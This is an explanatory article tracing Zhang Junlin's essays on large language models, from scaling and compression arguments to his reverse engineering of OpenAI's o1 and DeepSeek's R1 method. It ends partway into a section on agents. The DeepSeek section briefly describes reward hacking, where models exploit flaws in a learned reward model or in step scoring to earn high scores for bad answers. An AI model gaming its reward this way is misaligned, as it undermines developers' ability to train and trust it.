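# Zhang Junlin on the future of AI capabilities and the path to AGI

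## Who Zhang Junlin is, and what he expected when ChatGPT appeared

Zhang Junlin (张俊林) is a Chinese researcher in recommendation systems and language technology who writes long essays in Chinese about how large language models work and where they are heading. In January 2023, within about two months of ChatGPT's release, he published one of them, 通向AGI之路：大型语言模型（LLM）技术精要 ("The Road to AGI: Technical Essentials of Large Language Models"), on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. He was then head of new-technology research and development at Weibo, the Chinese microblogging service.

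His research papers from Weibo deal with a different problem, which is how a social network chooses the items to show a user. It does this partly by estimating the click-through rate, the probability that the user will click on a given item. Wang, She and Zhang (2021), in *MaskNet*, argued that the feed-forward layers then standard in ranking models, which add up weighted inputs, are inefficient at capturing combinations of features. They added a small two-layer network that reads the whole input and computes a list of weights, called the mask. The model multiplies each element of a layer by the corresponding weight, which amplifies informative signals and damps noise. The resulting models beat established competitors on three real-world datasets. Zhang also co-wrote FiBiNET, an earlier ranking model that *Dual-Stream MLP is All You Need for CTR Prediction* (2026) still cites. Zhang, Zheng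 and Zhang (2022), in *FiBiNet++*, reduced the model's parameters outside the embedding layer by a factor of 12 to 16 while improving its performance. These papers are not about large language models, and in January 2023 Zhang wrote about those models mainly as a reader of other people's experiments.

### The basic terms

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers inside it, often many billions of them. The model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In next-token prediction, the model uses the tokens so far to assign a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Training then adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The loss measures how badly the model predicts, so lower is better.

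Pre-training is the first and broadest stage of this learning. Post-training then shapes the model's behavior, for instance by having it imitate good answers to instructions, or by reinforcement learning, which makes good answers more likely by rewarding them.

A scaling law, as Wolfe, in *Scaling Laws for LLMs*, defines it, is an equation for how a model's test loss falls as some quantity, such as training compute, rises. A well-known version comes from DeepMind's 2022 work on a model named Chinchilla:

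$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants the researchers fitted to their measurements. More parameters reduce the second term, and more training data reduces the third. Neither changes $E$, the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text. The equation describes prediction error and does not by itself show which abilities appear at which loss.

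Test-time compute is the computing power a model uses while answering. One use of it is writing a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps. A reasoning model is an LLM trained to write such steps before it answers. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a browser or a code editor.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Zhang's January essay has the term in its title, but the English digest does not define it. In the digest, AGI is the end point of a progression in which one general model replaces many specialized ones and eventually extends beyond text to images, sound and robots.

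### Why he thought the research paradigm had changed

That digest, the unsigned *Paradigm Shifts in Large Language Model Research and Future Directions*, condenses the essay as reprinted by DataFunTalk, a Chinese community for data and AI practitioners. It opens with the gap between Chinese laboratories and the leaders. After Google released the language model BERT in 2018, Chinese research kept pace for a couple of years. OpenAI released GPT-3 in mid-2020, and Zhang estimated that OpenAI had since been about six months ahead of Google and two years ahead of Chinese teams. He thought the followers had fallen behind because they misunderstood what GPT-3 was for, more than because they lacked computing power.

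His reasons lie in two shifts in how language systems are built. Before BERT, engineers commonly built them in stages: one program labeled the parts of speech, another parsed the sentence, and a third used the results to translate or answer a question. The first shift was to models that pre-train on general text and then train a little more on the target task (fine-tuning). These models learn grammar along the way, so many of the intermediate tasks became unnecessary. The second shift removes the fine-tuning for each task as well. GPT-3 showed that a generative model could attempt a new task from a description alone (zero-shot) or from a few examples in the input (few-shot). On this view, a laboratory that kept tuning a separate model for every task was improving a method that would soon be obsolete, however good its results.

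Fu, Khot and Peng (2022) said something similar in an essay finished ten days before ChatGPT's release. They described a potential paradigm shift from fine-tuning small models to giving large ones examples in the prompt. But they were more cautious than Zhang. They wanted very clear reasons before anyone switched, because large models were expensive, hard to use and perhaps only mediocre in their results.

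Zhang has mostly turned out to be right. In *Lecture 11*, from a Cambridge course on language processing, Chen and Sun (2024) list pre-training with fine-tuning as one paradigm and prompting with LLMs as the next. They describe the newest paradigm as aimed at real-world problems, while earlier ones worked on traditional tasks. Quanta Magazine's (2025) oral history of the period puts GPT-3 and the phrase "a field in crisis" together in its chapter on 2020 to 2022, which fits Zhang's choice of GPT-3 over ChatGPT as the turning point. Using a separate model for each task went out of fashion, but fine-tuning did not disappear. The survey *Large language models meet NLP* still divides the field into methods that leave the parameters frozen and methods that change them, and Zhang's own advice for reproducing ChatGPT included fine-tuning on real users' prompts.

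### What he expected from larger models

The first of the essay's eight directions for future research was to find out how far scaling could go. Zhang relied on scaling laws for the general trend and on Chinchilla for the method, which is to enlarge the model and its training data together. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. (The digest lists 300 billion tokens for Chinchilla, but that is Gopher's figure.) Training compute is roughly six times parameters times tokens, so the two models took about the same compute to train, and Chinchilla performed better despite being smaller.

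A falling loss does not necessarily mean steady progress on every task, and the essay described three patterns. On tasks that depend mostly on knowledge, performance improves smoothly with model size. Other abilities are emergent, meaning that they are almost absent in small models and appear only past some size threshold. On a few tasks the curve is U-shaped, with medium-sized models doing worse than small ones and large models doing better again.

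Of the three, emergence matters most for forecasting AGI, because it implies that bigger models may have abilities that were not apparent in smaller ones. It is also the most contested. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023 that many apparent jumps in ability come from how researchers score the tests. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and earns credit only if all ten are right. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time solves about 11% of such problems; at 95% per step it solves about 60%, and at 99% about 90%. The score rises sharply even though the underlying skill improves gradually. This makes emergence less mysterious, but a user who needs the whole problem solved will still see a sudden change.

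The field's attention shifted before anyone had found the ceiling. *LLM推理时计算技术详解* (deephub, 2026), a Chinese explainer on test-time compute, describes the trend of 2025 as prioritizing the answering stage over more training. *Reasoning LLMs* (Po, 2026), a lecture at City University of Hong Kong, describes the industry as moving from next-token prediction to "compute-heavy deliberation". Neither shows that larger pre-training runs had stopped working, but they do suggest that the January question of how far one can scale a model was too narrow, because there was more than one thing to scale. Zhang returned to this in 2025 with an argument about successive S-curves.

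### How he thought reasoning could improve

Complex reasoning was second on the list, and Zhang could point to specific methods for improving it. Most are ways of writing the input. One can add "Let's think step by step" to a question, or show the model a few worked solutions so that it produces its own in the same style. Least-to-most prompting has the model break a hard problem into easier sub-questions first. In self-consistency, the model solves the same problem several times by different routes, and the most frequent result is chosen as the final answer.

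These methods don't change the model's parameters, so the essay treated them as unlocking abilities the model already had. Self-consistency, for example, takes a majority vote over several attempts, which strengthens whatever tendency the model already has. If a model is right 60% of the time on a question with two possible answers, and its attempts are independent, a majority vote over five of them would be right about 68% of the time. If the model were right only 40% of the time, the same vote would lower its accuracy to about 32%.

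Strengthening the tendency itself requires changing the training, and the essay proposed using program code. Models such as OpenAI's Codex, which were trained on a mix of code and ordinary text, did substantially better on reasoning tests, and the essay suggested that this was because models learn algorithmic patterns of thought from code. That explanation was plausible, but it rested on a correlation, and Codex-type models may have differed from their rivals in other ways too.

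Reasoning did become the center of the field. deephub now classes chain of thought and self-consistency as forms of test-time compute, with the first adding depth and the second breadth. It reports that such techniques reached 87.5% accuracy on ARC-AGI, a test made of abstract puzzles, at more than $1,000 per task, while LLMs without them usually got less than 25%. This comparison somewhat overstates the techniques' effect, because the high score belongs to OpenAI's o3, which the company had also trained to reason by reinforcement learning. Po distinguishes between drawing reasoning out of a frozen model by prompting and training a model to reason. Zhang picked the right problem early, but the digest of his essay doesn't mention reinforcement learning for reasoning, the method that later advanced it most. It covers prompting at length and training with code more briefly.

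### The other six directions

The remaining items are more research priorities than forecasts. They are easier to get right than dated predictions, because a priority proves right if researchers simply take it up.

Zhang wanted LLMs to learn from images, sound and robotics on the way to AGI, and developers did extend them in all three. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics, introduced in March 2025, builds on a general-purpose model and turns what a robot sees and a plain-language instruction into movements. The extension was therefore possible, but it may or may not contribute to general intelligence. By 2024 Zhang himself was ranking such extensions below reasoning.

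He also asked for more natural ways for people to interact with the models. In early 2023, getting a good answer could depend on knowing the right phrase to add to the prompt. Training reasoning into the model, the second of Po's two routes, partly removes that need, because the model writes out its steps without the phrase.

The call for harder tests, built around what users need, was a response to models' rising benchmark scores. By 2020, Quanta Magazine recounts, models were approaching and passing the "human baselines" on various language benchmarks, while researchers disagreed about what such scores meant. Harder tests followed, including Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions released in January 2025. Making tests harder was easier than basing them on users' needs. An exam of expert questions is a poor measure of whether a model is useful to its users. Chatbot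 Arena, a site that has ranked models since 2023 by users' votes between two anonymous answers, comes closer to measuring that.

The need for better and more varied data follows almost directly from the Chinchilla result. Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens for every parameter. At the same ratio, a model with a trillion parameters, all of them in use, would need 20 trillion tokens, and the supply of good text is finite. One response has been to train models on data they generate themselves. In reinforcement learning for reasoning, a model searches for solutions by trial and error, and the successful attempts become training data. This works best where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding, so it only partly meets Zhang's wish for more varied data.

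To keep costs down, Zhang favored sparse models. An ordinary, dense network uses all its parameters for every token. A sparse one contains many sub-networks and a router that sends each token to a few of them, so the model can grow without a matching rise in computation per token. The industry followed this direction most closely. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025, has about a trillion parameters and uses about 32 billion of them (roughly 3%) for each token.

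Knowledge editing, last on the list, has fared less well. It assumes that an LLM stores grammar mainly in its lower and middle layers and world knowledge mainly in its middle and upper ones, where the feed-forward parts of the network act as a memory that returns a stored value for a matching key. If so, one could correct an outdated fact in place. The essay's example was changing the British prime minister from Boris Johnson to Rishi Sunak. The alternatives were to find and remove the original training text, or to fine-tune on corrected examples and risk damaging other knowledge. But someone has to repeat the edit whenever the fact changes, as it did when Sunak left office in July 2024. Looking the fact up is simpler, and OpenAI added web search to ChatGPT that October. Zhang had partly anticipated this too. His practical advice included models that retrieve documents, though he recommended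 them as a way to keep parameter counts down.

The digest gives no year for AGI. It also doesn't explain why a model that only predicts the next token should become intelligent. Zhang had drafted a section on that question for the January essay but cut it before publication because the piece was already too long and he thought his evidence was thin.

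## Why he thought predicting the next word could lead to AGI

In the spring of 2023 Zhang returned to the question he had cut from the January essay. His second long piece, 世界的参数倒影 ("The World's Reflection in Parameters"), asks in its subtitle why GPT can produce intelligence through next-token prediction. The deleted section had answered that the model builds a hidden knowledge graph, a web of linked concepts, in its parameters. In that account, a prompt activates some of the concepts, and the activation spreads along the links. A few months later Zhang found this explanation shallow, though he didn't call it wrong. He replaced it with an argument about data compression, which he took from OpenAI, and his own conjecture about what forms inside a trained network.

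### The octopus and its opponents

The essay opens with the octopus test, which Bender and Koller devised in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) to argue that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning. Two English speakers stranded on neighboring islands talk by telegraph through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus that knows no English taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. Then it cuts the cable and answers both castaways itself. They may never notice, but the octopus has never connected the word "coconut" with a coconut, so its messages seem to carry no meaning.

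Zhang asks his readers to put GPT-4 in the octopus's place. He lists Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and the linguist Noam Chomsky among those who deny that next-token prediction can produce intelligence. He puts OpenAI and the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton on the other side. Zhang sides with Hinton but admits that their side had no explanation likely to satisfy an opponent. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reports Hinton's argument that models already reason by predicting the next symbol, and that prediction is "a pretty plausible theory of how the brain is learning".

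Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* develops the same comparison, saying that on the level where an AI predicts tokens, a person predicts the next piece of sense data. Zhang's version treats evolution as a pre-training run, with genes as the parameters and "Next Person's survival Prediction" as the task. Such analogies show that a simple training goal can produce a complicated result, but not that predicting text does. Zhang turned to compression to make that case.

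### Prediction as compression

His source was Jack Rae, a team lead at OpenAI who had earlier led DeepMind's language-model group. Rae spoke on "Compression for AGI" at a Stanford seminar on February 27, 2023. According to the abstract in *MLSys Seminar Episodes 76 + 77* (Fu, 2023), sent to the mailing list, statistical models that compress their data better also learn more general capabilities from it. Zhang found the talk around March, and its angle was entirely new to him, though he later learned that the idea was much older than OpenAI.

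In Zhang's retelling, Xiaoshuai on Earth wants to send a text to Xiaomei on Mars in as few bits as possible, without losing a character. He first sends her the code of an untrained GPT model with its random seed, so that they start with identical copies. He then trains his copy on the text one token at a time. He uses the model's probabilities for the next token to encode the actual one in a few bits, sends the bits and updates the model. Xiaomei's copy has been trained on the same text so far and computes the same probabilities, so she can decode the token and make the same update. By the end she has both the whole text and a trained model.

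The two copies have to produce exactly the same results. This was difficult for the LLM-based compressor in UW SyFI Lab's *Meet LLMc* (2025), because the low-level routines that run these models can give slightly different results each time.

The encoding method is arithmetic coding. Zhang's example has a vocabulary of four words, and the next word is "MaskNet", the name of his own ranking model. GPT's top prediction is "too", and it gives "MaskNet" a probability of only 0.2. Xiaoshuai, the sender, divides the interval from 0 to 1 among the four words in proportion to their probabilities, and "MaskNet" gets the range from 0.4 to 0.6. Any number in that range identifies the word. The one with the shortest binary form is 0.5, which is 0.1 in binary, so Xiaoshuai sends only the digit 1.

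One bit is less than the word should cost. The ideal cost is

$$-\log_2(0.2) \approx 2.32 \text{ bits}$$

The lone 1 works only because Xiaomei knows nothing comes after it. If more digits follow, a binary number beginning 0.1 could lie anywhere from 0.5 to 1, and most of that range belongs to other words. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) shows the same problem with the string "AIXI". The code 0101 fits several possible last letters, so it has to be lengthened to 0101010. For "MaskNet", a code that stays unambiguous whatever follows takes four bits (1000, which covers 0.5 to 0.5625).

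A real arithmetic coder doesn't pay that overhead on every word. It divides the stretch from 0.4 to 0.6 again for the next word, then divides the resulting piece, and chooses a number only at the end. A thousand words with a probability of 0.2 each would therefore need about 2,322 bits, plus at most two. Coding them separately at four bits each would take 4,000, and Zhang's one bit each would give an impossible 1,000. As *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) sets out, the length $L$ of the whole message, in bits, comes close to the sum of the ideal costs of its tokens:

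$$L \approx -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log_2 P(w_t \mid w_{<t})$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens, $w_t$ is the $t$-th token, and $w_{<t}$ is all the tokens before it. Zhang gives the correct figure per token a little later, so the slip affects only his example.

The same sum is the model's training loss, apart from a constant factor if the loss uses natural logarithms, so reducing the loss reduces the number of bits Xiaoshuai has to send. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1 would leave him nothing to send, and one that gave every token the same probability would save him nothing. Zhang placed real models between these extremes and treated their position as a measure of intelligence.

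That last step goes beyond the mathematics. Zhang defended it with the minimum description length principle, which holds that the best explanation of data is the shortest accurate description of it. A list of the first 10,000 prime numbers is long, but one sentence can replace it if the reader understands what a prime is. He tried a reworded question about primes on GPT-3.5 and a smaller model. GPT-3.5 handled it, while the smaller model produced nonsense. This result is suggestive, but it comes from only one question put to two models.

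Broader evidence comes from *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024), which found a linear relation between how well models compress text and how well they do on tests. But a model can get better at compressing one kind of data without gaining any general ability. Delétang and colleagues trained a small network of 3.2 million parameters on Wikipedia alone. It reduced Wikipedia text to 17% of its original size, about half the size the standard program gzip achieved, but more than doubled the size of image data. Llama 2, a far larger model trained mainly on text, reduced the same images to 53.4%, better than the image format PNG at 58.5%. So how well a model compresses data unlike its training data is better evidence of general ability than how well it compresses familiar text.

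### Whether LLaMA beat the record

Zhang said that LLaMA, Meta's family of language models, compressed text by a factor of about 14, compared with a record of 8.7 in the Hutter Prize, a contest to compress part of Wikipedia. He reasoned that if ordinary compressors rely on word frequencies and repeated patterns, LLaMA's extra compression probably comes from a deeper understanding of the text.

The comparison is weak because the two figures come from different data under different rules. The LLaMA figure comes from summing the model's losses over its own training data and adding only the size of the code that starts the process. Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge* sets a fixed one-gigabyte file and counts the decompressor as part of the result. It also limits memory to less than 10 GB and running time to 50 hours. The record was 8.67 when Zhang wrote, and it rose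 to 9.03 in September 2024.

Delétang and colleagues used the seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 to compress that same Wikipedia file to 8.9% of its original size. But the model's parameters take up 14 GB, and when the researchers counted them, the result was 14 times larger than the original file.

Within his setup, Zhang can legitimately leave out the size of the model's parameters, because Xiaomei trains the model herself and nobody has to send them to her. But she must repeat LLaMA's entire training run to read the message. *Towards a Better Hutter Prize* calculates that, under the prize's accounting, a model one terabyte larger that saved 0.01 bits per byte would have to compress about 800 terabytes of text before the savings made up for its extra size. It also reports that a Transformer (the type of network behind LLMs) with 56 million parameters beat CMIX, from the same line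 of programs as the recent prize winners, once it could use a graphics processor. Zhang was therefore probably right that neural predictors compress better when they have enough computing power, but the gap between 14 and 8.7 still can't measure how much they understand.

### What the model loses

Rae stressed that the compression is lossless, and rejected the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang's description of ChatGPT as a lossy copy of the internet. Zhang thought Rae's account somewhat overstated. The model often mispredicts, and the text survives intact only because arithmetic coding supplies the missing information. He wrote that lossless compression equals the LLM's lossy compression plus the compensation from arithmetic coding. Someone who uses the finished model gets only the parameters, without the corrections, so for that user Chiang's description is closer to the truth.

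This needn't count against the model's intelligence. Conklin's *I am, myself, a lossy compression* treats LLM training as lossy compression and compares it to a JPEG, which can be an eighth the size of the raw photo with no visible difference. On this view, the model generalizes because it discards detail, so how well it generalizes depends on what it keeps. In a December 2025 interview with Machine Learning Street Talk's *The Mathematical Foundations of Intelligence [Professor Yi Ma]* (2025), Yi Ma, whose own theory of intelligence starts from parsimony, questioned whether LLMs get from memorization to real abstraction. Zhang also pointed out that OpenAI had named a means and a goal without explaining what kind of intelligence prediction puts into the model.

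### Circuit competition

To answer the question, he collected what researchers had found inside trained networks. Some neurons respond to only one thing, such as French text, while others respond to many unrelated things. Lower layers hold many concrete features, packed into overlapping combinations of neurons. Higher layers hold fewer, more abstract features, which more often have their own neurons.

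Researchers had also traced circuits, the paths along which information flows when a model does a particular task. Given "The war lasted from the year 17YY to the year 17", with digits in place of YY, GPT-2 tends to continue with a later year. In the middle layers, attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, pick out the first year. Feed-forward layers above them make the comparison. When a word comes up again, a simpler circuit called the induction head copies whatever followed that word last time. Induction heads are also part of a larger circuit that predicts which of two names should end a sentence.

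Zhang built what he called the circuit competition conjecture from these pieces. He supposed that a model first acquires layers of knowledge during training. It learns frequent, general and concrete items early, because they appear often in the training data and give it many chances to correct its mistakes. Rare and abstract items need more data. The model then forms task circuits on top of this knowledge, each leading from a type of input to its answer. It forms them because they lower the loss, as a circuit for simple arithmetic does when the text is full of sums like 13+24=37.

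He then assumed that training leads the model to reuse small circuits in many larger ones, since this saves parameters. Similar tasks would share many of these small circuits, especially in the lower layers, so a prompt meant for one task would partly activate the circuits for others. Normally the right circuit grows stronger from layer to layer while the others weaken. If a wrong circuit becomes the strongest, the model gives a wrong answer. If two circuits are about equally strong, the output may blend them into something plausible but false, which was Zhang's explanation of hallucination. The circuits for complicated tasks overlap with more of the others, so the model fails at these tasks more often.

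In Zhang's account, worked examples in a prompt make the right circuit easier to activate, and examples with written-out steps activate a longer, more detailed one. He guessed that the circuits for step-by-step reasoning form when the training data include code and scientific papers, where each line depends closely on the ones before. He presented all this as an unverified conjecture and told readers to treat it with caution.

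### A sharper picture of the world

The conjecture led Zhang to predict that small models form a coarse, blurred picture of the world and larger ones form a picture in higher resolution. One finding he used, from *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, is that switching off the neuron for French made a small model's predictions much worse but hardly changed a large model's. The study attributes this to a large model splitting a feature into several, each for a different context. Zhang gave the example of a small model with one neuron for the word "return" and a large one with separate neurons for "return" in Python and in C++.

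The essay's title comes from the same idea. People observe the world and encode what they see in text. Zhang argued that a model that learns to reproduce the text must recover some of the world behind it, as people see it. He expected more data and larger models to keep making this picture more accurate, but he did not say how quickly, and he discussed diminishing returns only later. He also gave no date for AGI, a term he used loosely here for a quality that models can have to varying degrees.

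Emergent abilities were a natural test. The "mirage" paper by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo traced sudden jumps in ability to the way researchers score tests. Zhang accepted that this explained some cases but doubted that it explained all of them. When a small model fails a task, it might lack the circuit for it, or it might have the circuit but other circuits override it. Zhang leaned toward the first explanation. The mirage results fit the second better, because if the right answer becomes steadily more probable as models grow, long before it becomes the top choice, part of the circuit is probably already there. Hannas and colleagues note that claims of emergence have since become rarer in the literature.

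He was most pessimistic about tuning. He wrote that any further training of a base model, including training it to follow instructions and respect human values, makes it lose some ability, even if nobody can say which. Tuning might strengthen one circuit so much that it overrides others when it shouldn't, or create a shortcut that bypasses useful circuits. He compared instruction tuning to Pavlov's conditioning because it ties a command to a circuit that already exists, so the model seems better without being more capable.

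Some evidence supported this at the time. In OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report, which Zhang cites, the model averaged 73.7% on a set of exams before its final training and 74.0% after it, while its confidence became a worse guide to whether it was right. But the general claim that any tuning makes a model worse at something is nearly impossible to refute if the loss can be in any ability. The claim that tuning adds no real ability has held up less well, because reinforcement learning, which also changes a pre-trained model, later improved reasoning a great deal.

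### What later studies found inside the models

In March 2025 Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, in which Lindsey and colleagues traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much larger model than the GPT-2 in Zhang's examples. According to Machine Pareidolia's *The Cathedral and the Stones*, when the model writes a rhyming poem, it picks candidate rhyme words before it starts the line that will end in one of them. So a model that produces one token at a time can still plan beyond the next one. This is evidence against the view that a language model is a parrot stitching phrases together. It also goes further than Zhang's account, which describes how a model chooses a single token.

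Parallel paths can cooperate as well as compete. To add two numbers, the model in the study uses one path to estimate the size of the sum and another to work out its last digit, then combines the results. The study's account of hallucination is closer to Zhang's. By default, the model tends to say that it doesn't know, but features that respond to familiar names suppress that answer. If they fire for a familiar name about which the model has little information, it may make up an answer.

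Here one circuit wrongly overrides another, much as Zhang imagined, but this is only one specific mechanism. It doesn't show that competition between overlapping circuits explains errors in general, and Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. A stronger test would be to collect many wrong answers, weaken the suspected competing circuit in each case and check whether the model then answers correctly.

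Later theoretical work also lends Zhang's view some support. *I Predict Therefore I Am*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, assumes that hidden concepts generate a text and proves that, under mild conditions, next-token prediction approximately recovers them. Zhang believed that human writing is generated this way, but a skeptic could still object that the concepts people write about are not the same as the world.

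### The Chinese skeptics

Many senior Chinese scientists raised that objection or a similar one. Hannas and colleagues, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, collected their public statements and found widespread doubt that LLMs alone would lead to general AI. Tang Jie, the founder of the LLM company Zhipu, thought scaling still had a long way to go but wanted models "embodied in the world". Huang Tiejun, former director of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, called what LLMs do "static emergence based on big data" and contrasted it with abilities that come from interacting with an environment. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University said one of the main problems was that LLMs don't truly understand the physical world.

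They share the octopus test's premise that text leaves out something essential. Zhang Junlin would reply that people have already put their experience of the world into writing. This is most convincing for facts and relations that people often write down, and least convincing for what they seldom put into words, such as how hard to grip a wet glass. Beijing's city government allowed for both possibilities in its plan of May 30, 2023, which had four items on developing large models and a fifth on finding other paths, including robots and brain-inspired systems.

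Zhu Songchun, who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, went furthest. He compared China's progress with LLMs to climbing Mount Everest when the aim is to reach the moon, and said that adding parameters to existing models could not produce general AI. He also said that LLMs lack mathematical reasoning, a criticism that reasoning models have since made outdated. But much of those models' skill comes from reinforcement learning and longer thinking, so their success doesn't refute his claim about adding parameters.

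## What he expected of reasoning models, agents and multimodality in 2024

OpenAI released an early version of o1, the first of those reasoning models, on September 12, 2024. In *Belajar untuk menalar dengan LLM* (2024), the Indonesian version of its announcement, OpenAI said it had used reinforcement learning to train o1 to produce a long internal chain of thought before answering. It reported that o1 reached the 89th percentile on competitive programming problems and placed among the top 500 students in the United States in a qualifier for the Mathematical Olympiad. OpenAI didn't explain the training in detail and showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning.

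Zhang tried to work out o1's method from the outside in his essay Reverse-o1：OpenAI o1原理逆向工程图解 ("Reverse-o1: An Illustrated Reverse Engineering of How OpenAI o1 Works"). Its claims about o1's inner workings are all inferences, drawn from OpenAI's public hints, its safety documentation, its prices and an analogy with AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess and Go. The technology accounts Baobao Algorithm Notes and Architect posted two unsigned English digests of the argument, both titled *Decoding OpenAI o1*, that don't name him.

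### How he thought o1 worked

Zhang thought the main advance was that o1 could find and correct its own mistakes. If an ordinary LLM gets a sign wrong in the second line of a calculation, it tends to carry the error through to the end. A model that corrects such errors as it goes can use much longer chains of thought.

He supposed that OpenAI had started with a fresh pre-training run, weighted toward mathematics, code and scientific papers, and then applied reinforcement learning with two kinds of reward. An output reward model scores only the final answer, perhaps +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong. A process reward model scores every step, so the model can learn from one bad line in an otherwise good solution. Step scores are expensive for people to write, but Architect describes a way to generate them automatically. The model finishes the problem many times from a given step, and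 the score is the share of attempts that succeed. If six of eight attempts succeed from the third step and only one of eight from the fourth, the mistake is probably in the fourth.

The most speculative part came from AlphaZero. From a board position, AlphaZero's network computes a policy (a probability for each possible move) and a value (an estimate of how the game will end). A tree search uses both to decide which lines of play to explore. Doing the same with text requires an equivalent of a move. Single tokens are impractical because a vocabulary of 100,000 allows $10^{50}$ sequences of ten tokens. Zhang proposed "thought-factors", such as breaking down the problem, proposing a hypothesis or checking a result. The model would pick a thought-factor, write the passage that carries it out, and estimate how likely the reasoning so far was to lead to a right answer. With ten thought-factors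 to choose from, there are $10^{10}$ sequences of ten, which are far easier to search.

He also inferred from the prices and safety documentation that o1 had at least three components: a main model, a second that summarized the hidden reasoning, and a pool of auxiliary models that probably ran the search. This was among his weaker inferences, since a price can also reflect how long a model thinks or what customers will pay. But Interconnects' *Reverse engineering OpenAI’s o1* also described o1 as "doing an online search for the user".

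### DeepSeek's simpler method

Four months later, on January 20, 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 and published the simpler recipe behind it. RLHF Book's *Lecture 5* calls the model "a surprisingly fast o1 replication". The accompanying paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes two models. For the first, R1-Zero, DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to an existing base model without first showing it any worked solutions.

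The Chinese explainer *论文专题讲解:DeepSeek-R1* (2025) says that the reward for each answer was the sum of two parts. The first was for accuracy, which a program checked by comparing a mathematical answer with the known one or running the model's code against tests. The second encouraged the model to put its reasoning between markers. DeepSeek used no learned reward model on reasoning tasks, either for steps or for final answers. In long training runs, models tend to exploit flaws in a learned reward model and get high scores for bad answers, which researchers call reward hacking.

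DeepSeek also did without a value estimate. Its algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), has the model answer the same question several times and compares the reward $r_i$ of each answer with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. If 4 of 16 answers are right and earn 1, while the others earn 0, each right answer gets an $A_i$ of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The supplement to the *Nature* version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (DeepSeek-AI Team, 2025), compares GRPO with PPO, the older type of algorithm mentioned in the account of o1 in Architect's digest. PPO normally trains a separate network to estimate the value.

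If all 16 answers are wrong, every $r_i$ equals the mean and the model learns nothing from that question, so the base model must already be able to solve some problems. This fits RLHF Book's observation that such training seems to have become viable only with base models from about 2024 onward. Zhang was right that a reasoning model depends on strong pre-training, though DeepSeek didn't need the special pre-training run he had imagined for o1.

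During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. It also began to check and reconsider its work, behaviors included in Zhang's thought-factors, although nobody had given it a list of them. But its output was hard to read and switched between languages. For R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the base model on a small set of long worked solutions and then trained it further in several stages.

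DeepSeek had also tried the more elaborate methods, step rewards and tree search. According to a reader's notes on the paper *DeepSeek R1 Incentivizing Reasoning Capability in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning*, step rewards failed because someone has to define what a step is, steps are hard to label, and the model exploits the scoring. Tree search failed because DeepSeek found it hard to train a good value model. It is much harder to judge how promising a half-finished proof is than to apply the rules of chess, which limit the legal moves and determine who has won.

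R1 reached roughly o1's level without step rewards or tree search, though OpenAI may have used them for o1. Zhang's reconstruction was therefore more complicated than necessary for building such a model, and according to RLHF Book, later models scaled up the simpler approach.

### What he expected better reasoning to bring

Zhang thought better reasoning would help small models in particular. A small model could handle the language and look up facts, while a component trained like o1 did the reasoning. DeepSeek soon improved small models' reasoning in a different way, by training six of them on solutions that its larger model, R1, had written. For a model with 32 billion parameters, this worked better than applying reinforcement learning directly. The method still required someone to build a large reasoning model first.

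He also expected a model with better logic to follow written safety rules, with less need for separate safety training. OpenAI described a similar approach, deliberative alignment, in December 2024. Its o-series models applied its written safety policies by reasoning about the text before they answered, though they still needed special training to do this.

His most ambitious hypothesis was that the method could extend beyond science and mathematics. An essay has no single correct answer, but a teacher can write down the criteria for a good one, and a developer could turn those criteria into a reward.

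The research group Epoch AI graded models on its own staff's work in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026). The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on those that called for judgment. When asked to design a graphic and given many examples of Epoch's style, Fable 5.1 crammed in too much information, while an Epoch designer made a clean, simple chart. Two years after Zhang's essay, the models were still weaker on work whose answers can't be checked automatically, though the study doesn't test his idea directly because it doesn't cover how developers rewarded the models in training.

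### Agents and many-step tasks

Unreliable judgment is a bigger problem for agents, which must complete many steps in a row. A common argument for improving the underlying model first is that small error rates compound. If errors are independent, raising per-step accuracy from 95% to 99% increases the success rate on ten-step problems, like those in the emergence debate, from about 60% to about 90%. Over a hundred steps, it increases the success rate from 0.6% to 37%.

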